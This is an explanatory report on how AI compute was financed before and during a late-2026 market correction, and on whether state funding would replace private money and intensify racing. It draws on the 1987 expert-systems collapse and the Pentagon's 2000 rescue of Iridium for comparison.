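# State-backed compute investment and the incentive to race after an AI market correction

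## How AI development is paid for and what happened to the money in late 2026

State-backed compute investment is public money spent on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A government can build a computing centre itself, lend to a company that builds one, buy shares in that company, or sign a long contract to use its machines. In the United States, where most of the world's AI spending takes place, private companies and their investors had paid for most of the compute up to 2026. In the autumn of that year, AI companies' share prices fell sharply and some lenders pulled back. This raised the question of whether governments, and defence ministries in particular, would pay instead if private money for AI shrank. It also raised the questions of whether publicly funded AI would be more secret and less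 bound by safety limits, and whether rival states would then compete harder and with less care.

### What compute costs and who pays

Builders measure a data centre's size by the electricity it draws. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor, and a gigawatt of AI data centres costs roughly $50 billion. That figure is based on the plans of Nebius, a "neocloud", meaning one of the smaller companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Nebius expects 5 gigawatts to need roughly $250 billion. This is one company's estimate, and others will pay more or less, but it gives the order of magnitude.

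The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies that build most AI data centres. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up what five companies expected to spend in 2026 on long-lived assets, known as capital spending. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. The total of $828 billion is a ceiling, since three of the five gave only upper limits, and it includes spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. It leaves out Oracle and all the neoclouds. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the big hyperscalers spent approximately $380 billion in 2025, so spending roughly doubled in a year.

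For a long time these companies paid for data centres out of their own earnings from businesses such as Amazon's retail sales, Google's and Meta's advertising, and Microsoft's software subscriptions. According to Chicago Booth, the largest technology companies still covered most of their capital spending from operating cash through 2024. By 2026 even the strongest had little to spare. Microsoft generated almost $183 billion of operating cash in its latest financial year and expected to spend about $170 billion in 2026, though the two periods do not match exactly. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative at four of the five companies in the third quarter of 2026, with Microsoft the exception.

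A company in that position has to find outside money. So do young developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which never had a search or retail business to fund them. They began with venture capital, in which a fund buys a stake in an unlisted company and hopes to sell it later for more. AI companies took 61 percent of the world's venture capital in 2025, a figure cited in Bego's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure* (2026). A more mature company can sell shares to the public. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion that way in November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic IPO sets record in week of 10% Nasdaq decline* (2026). A company doesn't have to repay its shareholders, so a falling share price does not by itself bankrupt it, but its next sale of shares will bring in less.

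Companies must pay interest and principal on their debt whether or not AI earns them anything. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, over three times their average for the previous five years (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026, *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*). In January 2026, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published *Financing the AI boom*. In it, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected the shift from cash to debt to continue. They also expected a fast-growing role for private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks or bond markets.

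Much of this borrowing never appears as debt in the accounts of the company that will use the data centre. A hyperscaler signs a long lease on a data centre that someone else will own, and the owner borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules the hyperscaler books the lease only when the building and its chips go into use, so the lease stays off its balance sheet during the years of construction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, gives the example of Hyperion, Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, where the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80 percent of the joint venture. A second analysis from the Bank for International Settlements, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing".

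### The European Central Bank's findings

The November 2026 edition of the European Central Bank's (ECB) twice-yearly survey of financial risks gave AI debt a prominent place. Free cash flow had turned negative that year for most hyperscalers, according to *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish summary of the survey, and the companies had issued over $200 billion of bonds in the American market alone. The ECB estimated that eight companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, had more than $4 trillion of commitments outside the balance sheet at the end of June. The US Federal Reserve had counted more than $3 trillion the day before, for seven companies and by a different method. Visible debt was much smaller, at about $350 billion for five big builders in the summer, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI debt just hit $350bn*, and those companies had paid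 only $10 billion of interest in the previous year.

Two other features of this financing affect how long it can last. Chipmakers often finance their own customers, so part of their sales is funded by their own loans and investments. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote that this circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The debts also last longer than the useful life of much of what they pay for, especially advanced chips.

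In a paper for the ECB's 2026 forum on central banking, the economist Torsten Slok (2026) takes a calmer view. Slok points out that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds now supply much of the money. Bank depositors can leave overnight, but these lenders can wait decades for repayment, so a data centre with a useful life of 20 years suits them well. The building and its power lines may well last that long, but the chips inside will not, and even a patient lender can lose money on them. Lenders' ability to wait does make a sudden run on them less likely.

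### From October to December 2026

Lenders became wary before shareholders did. According to Parekh, global issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time in more than three years. Share prices kept rising until 6 October, when shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in AI data centres, reached a record high.

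The fall in share prices began with CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud. On 14 October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. That week CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value. The yield on one of its bonds rose above 15 percent, a level traders consider distressed, and bond prices implied a more than 60 percent chance that the company would miss payments. CoreWeave's chief executive called these moves irrational, and the shares later recovered some ground. But investors were worried that CoreWeave rents data centres for 15 years or more but lets the capacity to customers on shorter contracts.

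Investors then began to doubt the giants as the companies reported their earnings. On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell about 12 percent, their worst day on record, after the company's cash flow fell further below zero, as Ma (2026) reports in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*. The next day the Nasdaq, a share index heavy with technology companies, fell 2.9 percent.

On 3 November American voters gave the Democrats both chambers of Congress. They also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*. Shares rose the next day, but on 5 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, put the Nasdaq 11.9 percent below its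 October record. This was a market correction, conventionally defined as a drop of 10 percent or more from a recent peak.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid a personal scandal. On 19 November, Anthropic listed its shares in the largest public offering ever. The shares sold at $83, reached $115.10 on the first day, and closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). NPR reported in *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) that the Nasdaq lost 10 percent that week, its worst since March 2020.

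Share prices rebounded on Monday 23 November, when Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. Nvidia's shares soared and stock futures rose sharply. But on 4 December Nvidia fell almost 8 percent after a report that it would probably miss a deadline for filing its accounts, and CoreWeave fell 12 percent. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) connects the December drop with news that OpenAI was behind its sales target. OpenAI had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. Anthropic's shares rose 4 percent on 4 December, so investors were by then distinguishing between AI companies.

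### Why prices fell

President Trump blamed the election result for the crash of 5 November. MacCarthy and Klaus answer that AI shares had already fallen sharply weeks earlier, when investors began to doubt that revenue would ever match spending. The timing supports them, since shares in CoreWeave and Alphabet had both plunged before the vote and the market rose the day after it, though investors may have taken a day to react to the result. Data-centre politics still matters to the builders' prospects. MacCarthy and Klaus also cite an estimate that 41 percent of planned capacity is in states that back a pause.

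Interest rates more plausibly put gradual pressure on the market than caused a sudden fall. When rates rise, borrowing costs more and profits expected years from now are worth less today. Yields on ten-year US government bonds were near 5 percent in late November. But on 5 November the ten-year yield dropped from 4.90 to 4.84 percent, so a jump in rates cannot have caused the market's fall that day.

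Nvidia's troubles came later still, as the Nasdaq was already in a correction a week before Huang resigned. The scandal and a 20 November report that regulators were examining Nvidia's accounting probably deepened the worst week. The rise in Nvidia's shares on Huang's return also suggests this. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, argues that one company's crisis cannot explain a repricing of the whole market.

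Overinvestment therefore explains the start and breadth of the fall better than the other three explanations do, though they account for some of its speed. A few weeks of prices are too little evidence to settle which explanation is right. The feared shortfall in revenue had also not arrived on any large scale. Croucher notes that the ECB itself judged hyperscalers' earnings to have broadly kept pace with expectations so far.

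### Share prices, lending and spending

Share prices, lending and capital spending can fall separately, and only a fall in capital spending directly reduces the amount of compute built.

According to Bomey's figures, Nvidia's share price fell 47.5 percent between 6 October and 20 November, while the Nasdaq fell 17.9 percent and the S&P 500 fell 11.6 percent. The recovery after 23 November had not settled by the first week of December.

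Borrowing had become more expensive, and lenders had become more selective. Monthly figures vary widely, so the drop in the worldwide total from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September does not by itself show a collapse. Strong companies could still borrow, at a price. In the last week of October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, together nearly three times the September total. On 6 November the ECB's president, Lagarde (2026), told members of the European Parliament that heavy bond issuance had raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs, but that euro area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly. Weak companies were in difficulty. Nebius had raised perhaps a fifth of its $250 billion. SB Energy, a data-centre builder majority-owned by SoftBank, needed $174 billion, had not finished a single data centre, and had put its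 share listing on hold.

Capital spending had not fallen by 6 December 2026. Microsoft said in October that its spending would accelerate. Forecasts that Ma quotes had Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spending nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. Nvidia, whose orders are an early sign of its customers' plans, raised its revenue outlook for 2027 during the sell-off. The evidence of a slowdown came from individual sites. Parekh cites a count of at least 47 large projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or regulators blocked, during the year.

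The market had corrected, but the private money that companies spend on AI had not fallen. The correction could still lead to a funding contraction. Companies with negative free cash flow can keep building only as long as outsiders fund them, and lower share prices and higher yields make that funding harder to get. Hyperscalers, however, have signed trillions of dollars of leases and purchase agreements, so they cannot stop at once even if they want to. Some deals do have exits. Anthropic, for example, can walk away from a $45 billion agreement with the neocloud Nscale if a project in West Virginia runs late. The market analyst Ed Yardeni, whom Ma quotes, expects the hyperscalers to keep finding finance and the neoclouds to cut back. If he is right, a contraction would start with the neoclouds, the borrowers that governments would find hardest to justify rescuing.

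### The claim that the state would step in

Suppose the private money did shrink. A worrying forecast then runs in three steps.

1. Public money replaces the private money that has gone.
2. The public money comes with less disclosure and weaker safety limits.
3. Governments that pay for AI on those terms have a stronger incentive to race, which here means giving up safety or caution for speed because each side fears that the other will arrive first.

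The steps can fail separately. A government might spend heavily on open machines for universities, or it might buy in secret and on so small a scale that no rival changes its plans. The comparison in step 2 also needs care, because private finance is only partly public. Anthropic had to publish accounts before it could list its shares, and they showed that its cash flow had turned positive in the first half of 2026, but the hyperscalers' leases stay off their balance sheets for years. Outsiders can learn little about whether a model is safe from either kind of financial disclosure.

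Katja Bego of Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, published a careful version of parts of this forecast in April 2026, half a year before the correction. Bego argues that developers of frontier models, the most capable and expensive kind, already gain from presenting their work as a strategic asset, and that selling to the state becomes more attractive if commercial growth dries up. Governments may in turn come to see these companies as too important to fail, which would let high spending last longer than the market alone would allow, and they may take over some of the spending on infrastructure. Closer ties between companies and their governments would feed distrust abroad and push other countries to build their own AI.

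She cautions that the military part of the AI market is growing but is still too small to offset the general level of AI capital spending. This matters a great deal for step 1. For scale, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the five companies' $828 billion is approaching total annual US defence spending, which is roughly $1 trillion. Bego adds that a loss of faith in large language models would not automatically send money into military AI, much of which is mature technology with little need for giant data centres.

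Her paper also describes a correction with quite different effects, in which investors who stop believing in expensive frontier models may turn to cheaper ones, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run. Bego divides the AI race into contests to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, and she expects a correction to shift effort away from the frontier. Countries that had spent less could then buy stranded equipment and hire engineers cheaply, although chips lose their value fast and the surviving giants might buy the equipment and hire the engineers first. She uses "race" more loosely than step 3 does, to mean competition in general, and competition over uses need not involve cutting corners on safety.

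Bego gives qualified support to step 1, and her account of growing distrust between governments partly explains how step 3 could happen. She does not argue for step 2, since her paper does not cover the governance of these technologies. She calls the paper's conclusions "inevitably speculative". MacCarthy and Klaus argue against step 3, suggesting that scarce compute would ease the race between developers.

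### A yardstick for public money

Announcements of public spending on AI come in billions, and a billion sounds large until one compares it with the private sums. A fixed yardstick makes the comparison possible. Take the $828 billion and suppose that it falls by 30 percent:

0.30 × $828 billion = $248.4 billion, or about $250 billion a year.

This report uses this amount as its reference shortfall. It is hypothetical, not a forecast, and forecasts in late 2026 still predicted growth. At Nebius's price, it would pay for about 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity a year, and it equals about a quarter of the American defence budget.

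The replacement share is the new public money divided by the private money that has gone. If governments found $25 billion a year of new money for compute, then

$25 billion ÷ $250 billion = 0.10,

and the state would have replaced about 10 percent. The other 90 percent would go unbuilt unless some other investor stepped in.

The share of lost private spending that public money could replace depends heavily on the size of the loss. If private spending fell by only 10 percent, or about $83 billion, the same $25 billion would replace 30 percent of the loss. Public money could also matter more than its share suggests if it went to only one or two frontier developers, since a single developer needs far less than $250 billion a year. Only new money that buys compute counts toward this share. A pledge of $100 billion over four years counts as $25 billion a year, and a government rescue that merely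 repaid a failed company's lenders would not count.

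## The collapse of the expert-systems market in 1987, when public funding fell as well

Companies sold AI products on a large scale once before, in the 1980s, and the market for them began to collapse in 1987. Japan, the United States and Britain all had government AI programmes at the time, so the episode is an early test of whether governments replace private funding when it falls. Public funding for AI also fell in the United States, and Britain declined to renew its programme at anything like the same size, while Japan kept funding its programme as planned.

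### Expert systems and Lisp machines

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. Programmers interview the specialist, turn what they learn into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and store the rules in a knowledge base. A separate component, the inference engine, finds the rules that fit the case and applies them to reach a conclusion. MYCIN, a medical diagnosis system from Stanford University, had only 475 rules, but writing them took twenty person-years.

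Companies bought expert systems in the early 1980s because specialists were scarce, and a program could in principle put one specialist's knowledge in every branch office. Because writing rules was slow, software firms began to sell "shells", which are inference engines with an empty knowledge base for the customer to fill. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist behind much of the early work on expert systems, helped start two of the best-known sellers, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

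Most of this software was written in Lisp, a programming language suited to handling symbols and rules, which ran slowly on the computers of the day. At the AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fifteen researchers shared one machine. A Lisp machine was a single-user computer with hardware designed for the language. Roland and Shiman (2002) record in *Strategic Computing* that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, promoted the development of Lisp machines in the mid-1970s. Public money therefore helped to create the private market.

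By 1987 ordinary workstations and desktop computers were fast enough to do the work of specialised Lisp machines for less money. Product revenue at Symbolics, the largest maker of Lisp machines, fell from $101.6 million in its 1986 financial year to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. Its rival Lisp Machine Inc. went bankrupt. According to Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately*, Texas Instruments lost money on its industrial automation and AI business that year, partly because a major customer had failed. That customer was presumably Lisp Machine Inc. An often-repeated estimate values the whole specialised hardware industry at half a billion dollars. That seems high for annual sales, since the market leader sold about $100 million a year.

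The software firms suffered as well. Tech Monitor reported that Teknowledge lost $6.7 million in a single quarter on sales of $3.8 million and cut 60 of its 200 jobs. Teknowledge's customers had also found that expert systems took a lot of work to build and did less than the sellers had promised. Cheaper hardware cannot explain the losses, since a software firm can move its product to the new machines.

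### Japan's programme and the two replies to it

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 and began it in 1982, planning to spend ten years developing computers that could reason with stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The government eventually spent more than ¥50 billion on it, about $400 million.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drafted an American programme in September 1982 and justified its cost by pointing to Japan, which he believed planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology. The finished plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost at about $600 million over the first five years, including $50 million in 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. The money was for faster chips, computers with many processors working in parallel, AI software and three military demonstrations.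 It was in addition to DARPA's existing computing budget.

DARPA's leaders did not much believe in the Japanese threat. Kahn and the agency's director, Robert Cooper, went to Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still used the threat to argue for funding. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", he later told Roland and Shiman, and he admitted that he had made the trip to collect material for the argument. Members of Congress were more willing to believe in the threat. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck had just published a book arguing that Japan was about to take over AI, and Feigenbaum repeated the warning in testimony to a House committee. A senior aide on another committee urged Cooper to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had asked for. President Reagan signed the funding into law in December 1983.

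A British delegation attended the 1981 conference in Tokyo at which Japan presented its plans, and within months ministers set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. The Alvey Programme ran for five years from 1983 with a budget of £350 million. The government paid £200 million and industry paid the rest. The programme covered chips, software engineering, expert systems and how people interact with computers.

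So the rivalry between governments took place during the boom, when private investors were enthusiastic too. It was less clearly a race in the strict sense of giving up caution for speed. Congress worried about losing another industry after cars and televisions, while DARPA justified its military projects by the need for smarter weapons to hold out against more numerous enemy forces.

### What happened to the budgets

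Roland and Shiman reconstruct what the American programme received each year:

| Financial year | 1983 plan ($ million) | Money received ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68.2 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102.3 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |
| 1990 | 150 | under 100 |

The funding shortfalls began before the market collapsed. In 1985 DARPA handed some of its chip research to the new missile-defence programme. That December Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which forced automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. Reagan exempted missile defence and military pay, so the rest of the Pentagon's budget had to shrink further, and DARPA's computing office lost almost a third of its money within months. The office's funding recovered in 1988, while Symbolics' sales were collapsing, but by 1990 it had fallen back below its 1987 level. These changes were too irregular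 to show what difference the crash made.

Within the total, though, the money moved away from AI. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over the computing office in autumn 1987. On an early trip to the West Coast, he called researchers one by one into a hotel dining hall and gave each fifteen minutes to justify their funding. IntelliCorp's lead researcher, Richard Fikes, called the experience "Kafkaesque". Schwartz told IntelliCorp and Teknowledge to expect no more support for their shells after their current contracts ended.

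The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Spending on expert systems dropped from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. Schwartz put what money he could spare into parallel computers, and over the next few years high-performance computing for science replaced machine intelligence as the programme's purpose. The programme closed almost unnoticed in June 1993, after spending $1 billion over ten years.

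Japan did not cut the Fifth Generation project when the American market collapsed, and the project ran to its planned end in 1992. In 1986, a British committee under the industrialist Austin Bide proposed a follow-on to Alvey costing about £1 billion. Ministers approved a far smaller one in 1988.

### Did officials lose faith along with the investors?

One explanation for the American cuts is that public funders had believed the same promises as private investors and stopped believing them at the same time. Some of the evidence supports this. Feigenbaum warned Congress about Japan, advised DARPA's favoured researchers and held a stake in companies that stood to gain from the spending. In 1984 DARPA hired those companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build a general-purpose shell that any military project could use. The shell was meant to lead to systems that could apply 12,000 rules a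 second, compared with 50 to 100 for existing ones. DARPA and the venture capitalists had backed the same people and much the same product, and both were disappointed when it arrived late and incomplete. Roland and Shiman trace the change of mood at DARPA to the commercial AI industry.

The public contract may even have made Teknowledge's position worse. General Motors, one of its main corporate investors, wanted software in C, which ran on ordinary computers, but DARPA would not let Teknowledge use its second contract to pay for the conversion from Lisp.

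But Schwartz had reasons for his cuts other than falling sales. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, he argued that expert systems worked because programmers had cleverly tailored them to narrow tasks, with no general theory of intelligence behind them. He therefore saw little reason to expect that a bigger budget would produce a general-purpose system, and he compared the effort to a galley whose crew was trying to "row to the moon". His cuts were also selective, which suggests that they did not come from a general loss of faith. He raised the budget for speech recognition, where researchers could show measurable progress, and for a self-driving vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

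Some people in government had doubted the promises from the start. In December 1984, at the height of the boom, two members of a Pentagon advisory panel dissented from its endorsement of the programme. One of them, the software engineer Frederick Brooks, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved.

The explanation is therefore about half right for the United States. Officials and investors reacted to the same disappointing products at about the same time, but Schwartz could see without a falling market that expert systems would not scale. The explanation says little about Japan, where officials kept paying throughout, or about Britain, where the Department of Trade and Industry was withdrawing from research in any field that it considered close to the market. That policy contributed at least as much as any doubts about AI to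 the refusal to renew Alvey on a large scale.

The cuts of the 1970s are a useful second test because hardly any private investors were involved, so officials had no market to follow. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that the field had fallen far short of its promises. He argued that methods which worked on toy problems broke down on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council then cut its support to all but a few universities.

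American funding tightened in the same decade, partly for political reasons. In 1970, at the height of anger over the Vietnam War, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct military use. Congress repealed the rule a year later, but the Pentagon continued to favor research with military uses. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, demanded practical results from AI researchers and sharply cut speech recognition work when it missed its targets.

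Japan's announcement brought the money back in both countries. Budgets for AI rose when politicians feared a foreign rival and fell when politicians wanted to save money or officials judged that the technology did not work. The rise in American defence research after 2001 also had a cause outside the technology market. If that pattern holds, a fall in AI share prices would not by itself bring in public money. Governments would also need to fear a rival, as several do in 2026.

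### Open research and military machines

The AI research that DARPA paid for in the 1980s was mostly open. DARPA cleared its 1983 plan for public release, including the yearly costs and the weapons it had in mind. By 1987 the money supported 153 projects at 91 institutions, many of them universities, and researchers published their results and discussed their work at regular meetings.

Secrecy became an issue when the research involved real military data. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built an expert system for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* but did not have security clearances and did not want them. They therefore had to guess what the navy's data looked like and fill the system with invented facts. Whenever the navy sent a version back for improvement, it first removed everything classified.

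DARPA was less open about the programme's overall results. It quietly dropped the goal of machine intelligence, and Congress did not call for a review. The agency had commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, then argued with them over who would control the findings and withdrew its funding. Roland had to file a freedom-of-information request to learn the programme's total cost.

The three military demonstrations were a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for the navy. The navy's system worked best. Staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii used it to track which ships were ready for duty, and it cut the work from fifteen hours to ninety minutes. The driverless vehicle passed obstacle-avoidance tests in 1987, but the army had shown little interest and Schwartz cancelled it.

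Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of an online discussion among researchers at a Xerox laboratory in 1981, opposed Strategic Computing on two main grounds. Its members argued that the military demonstrations shaped all the rest of the work, so that even a researcher designing chips or studying language would end up contributing to weapons that could kill without a human decision. They asked who would write a robot tank's rules of engagement, and how it would recognise children in its path. They also considered AI too unreliable for any role in nuclear war. They feared that the programme was a hidden part of Reagan's missile-defence plan, and doubted that anyone could write the complex software the plan required without errors. Severo Ornstein, a computer scientist and leading member of the group, said AI had been "full of false promises and hype".

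The critics were partly wrong about the programme's nuclear role. Roland and Shiman found no evidence of a hidden link to missile defence, and Cooper, who privately doubted that missile defence would work, had moved that research out of DARPA. But the critics were right about the danger. DARPA itself had written in 1983 that a defence against nuclear missiles would probably need "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, because people could not react in time. It also noted commanders' concern about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules of engagement might change quickly, and its answer was to develop more capable machines.

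The critics' fear about conventional weapons proved reasonable too. In 1986 DARPA added a project for an unmanned aircraft that would find and bomb targets far behind enemy lines. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky summarises a chapter he wrote in 1987 that described the whole programme as an effort to apply AI and other speculative technologies to weapons. That understates the share that went to universities for chips, computers and basic software, but it fairly describes how DARPA promoted the programme to the armed services.

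### How much of the lost money the state replaced

Nobody kept a full account of what private customers and investors withdrew from AI after 1987, so the replacement share has to be a rough estimate. The fall in Symbolics' product revenue between 1986 and 1988, $46 million, is a firm figure for one company. DARPA's budget for AI and robotics fell by about $16 million between 1987 and 1989. Using these figures,

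−$16 million ÷ $46 million ≈ −0.35.

The share is negative because government funding also fell. The real loss across the industry was larger than one company's, and using it would bring the share closer to zero but could not make it positive.

A more generous estimate includes all of Strategic Computing, which grew by about $30 million between 1987 and 1988, equal to 65 percent of Symbolics' loss or 6 percent of the half-billion-dollar industry. But the increase had disappeared by 1990, and much of the programme's money went to work other than AI.

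Some of that money did keep another kind of computer company in business for a while. Thinking Machines, a start-up that built parallel computers, sold many of them through DARPA, which placed at least sixteen of one model with research groups and other users. In 1993 Congress's auditors reported that the agency had made no major purchases from rivals of Thinking Machines and Intel. The official in charge lost his job that August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later. Some observers told Roland and Shiman that the company had depended on DARPA for so long that it never learned to sell to anyone else.

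### What is different now

Private spending on AI is vastly larger than it was in 1987. Even then, Schwartz thought the government's budget was "a drop in the bucket", after an IBM official told him that IBM spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes. At the 2026 rate of $828 billion a year, five companies spend as much in about eleven hours as Strategic Computing spent in ten years. Prices have roughly tripled since the 1980s, but even after adjusting for that, it takes them little more than a day. To replace a large part of a shortfall on this scale, a modern government would have to spend as much as a major department does, far more than it would on a research programme like DARPA's.

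The other large difference is that many more people now use the technology. A buyer in 1987 needed a special machine and staff with long training, and sellers had badly underestimated how much training the staff would need. Today people use AI on the phones and computers they already own.

Government reliance on AI could make public funding more durable than it was in the 1980s. Among DARPA's military projects, those with committed users fared best. Schwartz kept supporting a battle-planning system that the army liked but cancelled a driverless vehicle it had not asked for. A logistics program that came out of the same research helped the American military move supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, and its supporters said that this alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme. An army or a tax office that uses AI every day would resist losing it. But running existing models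 costs far less than building the next generation, so a government could protect its own use of AI without making up much of the $250 billion reference shortfall.

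## The telecom and dot-com bust of 2000 to 2002, when defence money rose

In December 2000 the Pentagon paid to keep a private system running because its own forces used it, as a government might do with AI. Investors had spent the late 1990s putting money into internet companies and the telephone, fibre and satellite networks that would carry their traffic. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000 and had lost 78 percent of its value by October 2002, and companies cut both their research budgets and their building plans. Between 2000 and 2004 the American defence research budget rose by about half after inflation. This seems to be much better evidence that the state steps in than 1987, when public and private money fell together. But the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest, because little of the new defence money went to the companies that were cutting back.

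### How Iridium failed and who bought it

Motorola, the American electronics company, announced the Iridium satellite telephone network in June 1990. According to *Iridium* (2002), a teaching case from NYU's Stern business school, Motorola mainly wanted to sell equipment and brought in partners to share the cost. Telecom Italia and France Telecom were among the partners that each put hundreds of millions of dollars into ground stations. The network's 66 low-orbit satellites passed calls to one another, so a handset worked anywhere on Earth, including the poles. The network cost at least $5 billion to build.

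Iridium's service began in November 1998 with a brick-sized phone. The phone cost $3,000 and calls cost $6 to $30 a minute, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium*. By then ordinary mobile phones worked in Paris and London, where Iridium had expected business travellers to need its phones. The company needed a million customers to break even. It had about 60,000 when it went bankrupt in August 1999, as Gilmore (2000) reported in *DoD Gets Global With Satellite-Phone System*.

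Iridium failed seven months before share prices peaked, and its own business plan was to blame. The bust later ended an attempt at a private rescue. In the spring of 2000 the creditors had almost secured $600 million from Craig McCaw, who had made a fortune in mobile phones, but he withdrew when technology shares fell. Motorola, which was still paying to operate the satellites, proposed to steer them out of orbit and let them burn up unless somebody made a suitable offer.

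Dan Colussy, a retired airline executive, assembled a group of four investors. Before approaching the banks, he and the engineer Mark Adams got Pentagon officials to promise $36 million a year of business if the purchase went through. Colussy then offered the creditors $25 million, half a cent per dollar of construction cost, and they accepted because nobody else was bidding.

Motorola then refused to hand over the satellites without full protection against lawsuits over falling debris. Colussy found a $3 billion insurance policy at Lloyd's of London, but Motorola said it was not enough. Colussy remembered a little-known federal law that lets the Pentagon take on the liabilities of contractors doing hazardous work. He had used it to fly Pan Am aircraft into Saigon during the Vietnam War. The defence secretary, William Cohen, had to approve its use personally. The sale closed in December 2000.

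### What $36 million a year paid for

The Department of Defense (2000) announced a 24-month, $72 million contract for Iridium satellite phone service. It gave 20,000 government users unlimited airtime, at $150 a month each, and options could extend it to December 2007 and raise its value to $252 million. The Navy needed more than twice its existing mobile satellite capacity, and the department also expected to use the phones for special forces, combat search and rescue, and work near the poles. Good Morning America's *Pentagon Moves to Keep Iridium Satellites Aloft* (2000) reported a less military motive as well, official concern that falling satellites might cause "widespread anxiety".

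The payment was tiny next to the cost of building the network:

$36 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.007, or 0.7 percent a year.

It was large next to the cost of running it. Motorola had charged $45 million a month to operate the satellites, and Boeing agreed to do it for $3.5 million. The Pentagon paid $3 million a month, so

$3 million ÷ $3.5 million ≈ 0.86.

Public money covered about 86 percent of the operator's fee, but not the company's staff, sales or other costs. The same payment would have covered only 7 percent of Motorola's old fee. The small public payment was enough only because private investors had already taken their losses. Bankruptcy freed the company from interest on about $5 billion of debt, and the new owners cut costs to 8 percent of their former level and rehired only 200 of the 600 staff. The Pentagon repaid none of the money spent on construction, and by this report's measure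 it replaced none of the private money that had built the system.

The $72 million also excludes the liability protection, without which Motorola would not have sold. Such a guarantee costs the government nothing unless something goes wrong, so it hardly shows in a budget. Any total of public support for AI companies would have to count guarantees separately.

The terms were fairly open. The Department of Defense published the price, length and purpose, and the network went on serving civilian customers, later including Australian ranchers and fishing fleets. The military's traffic was secret and ran through a separate ground station in Hawaii, and the department planned a classified service for its users and selected allies. The only contested safety issue was falling debris, which the parties settled by moving the risk to the public. Rivalry with another state seems to have played no part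 in the decision.

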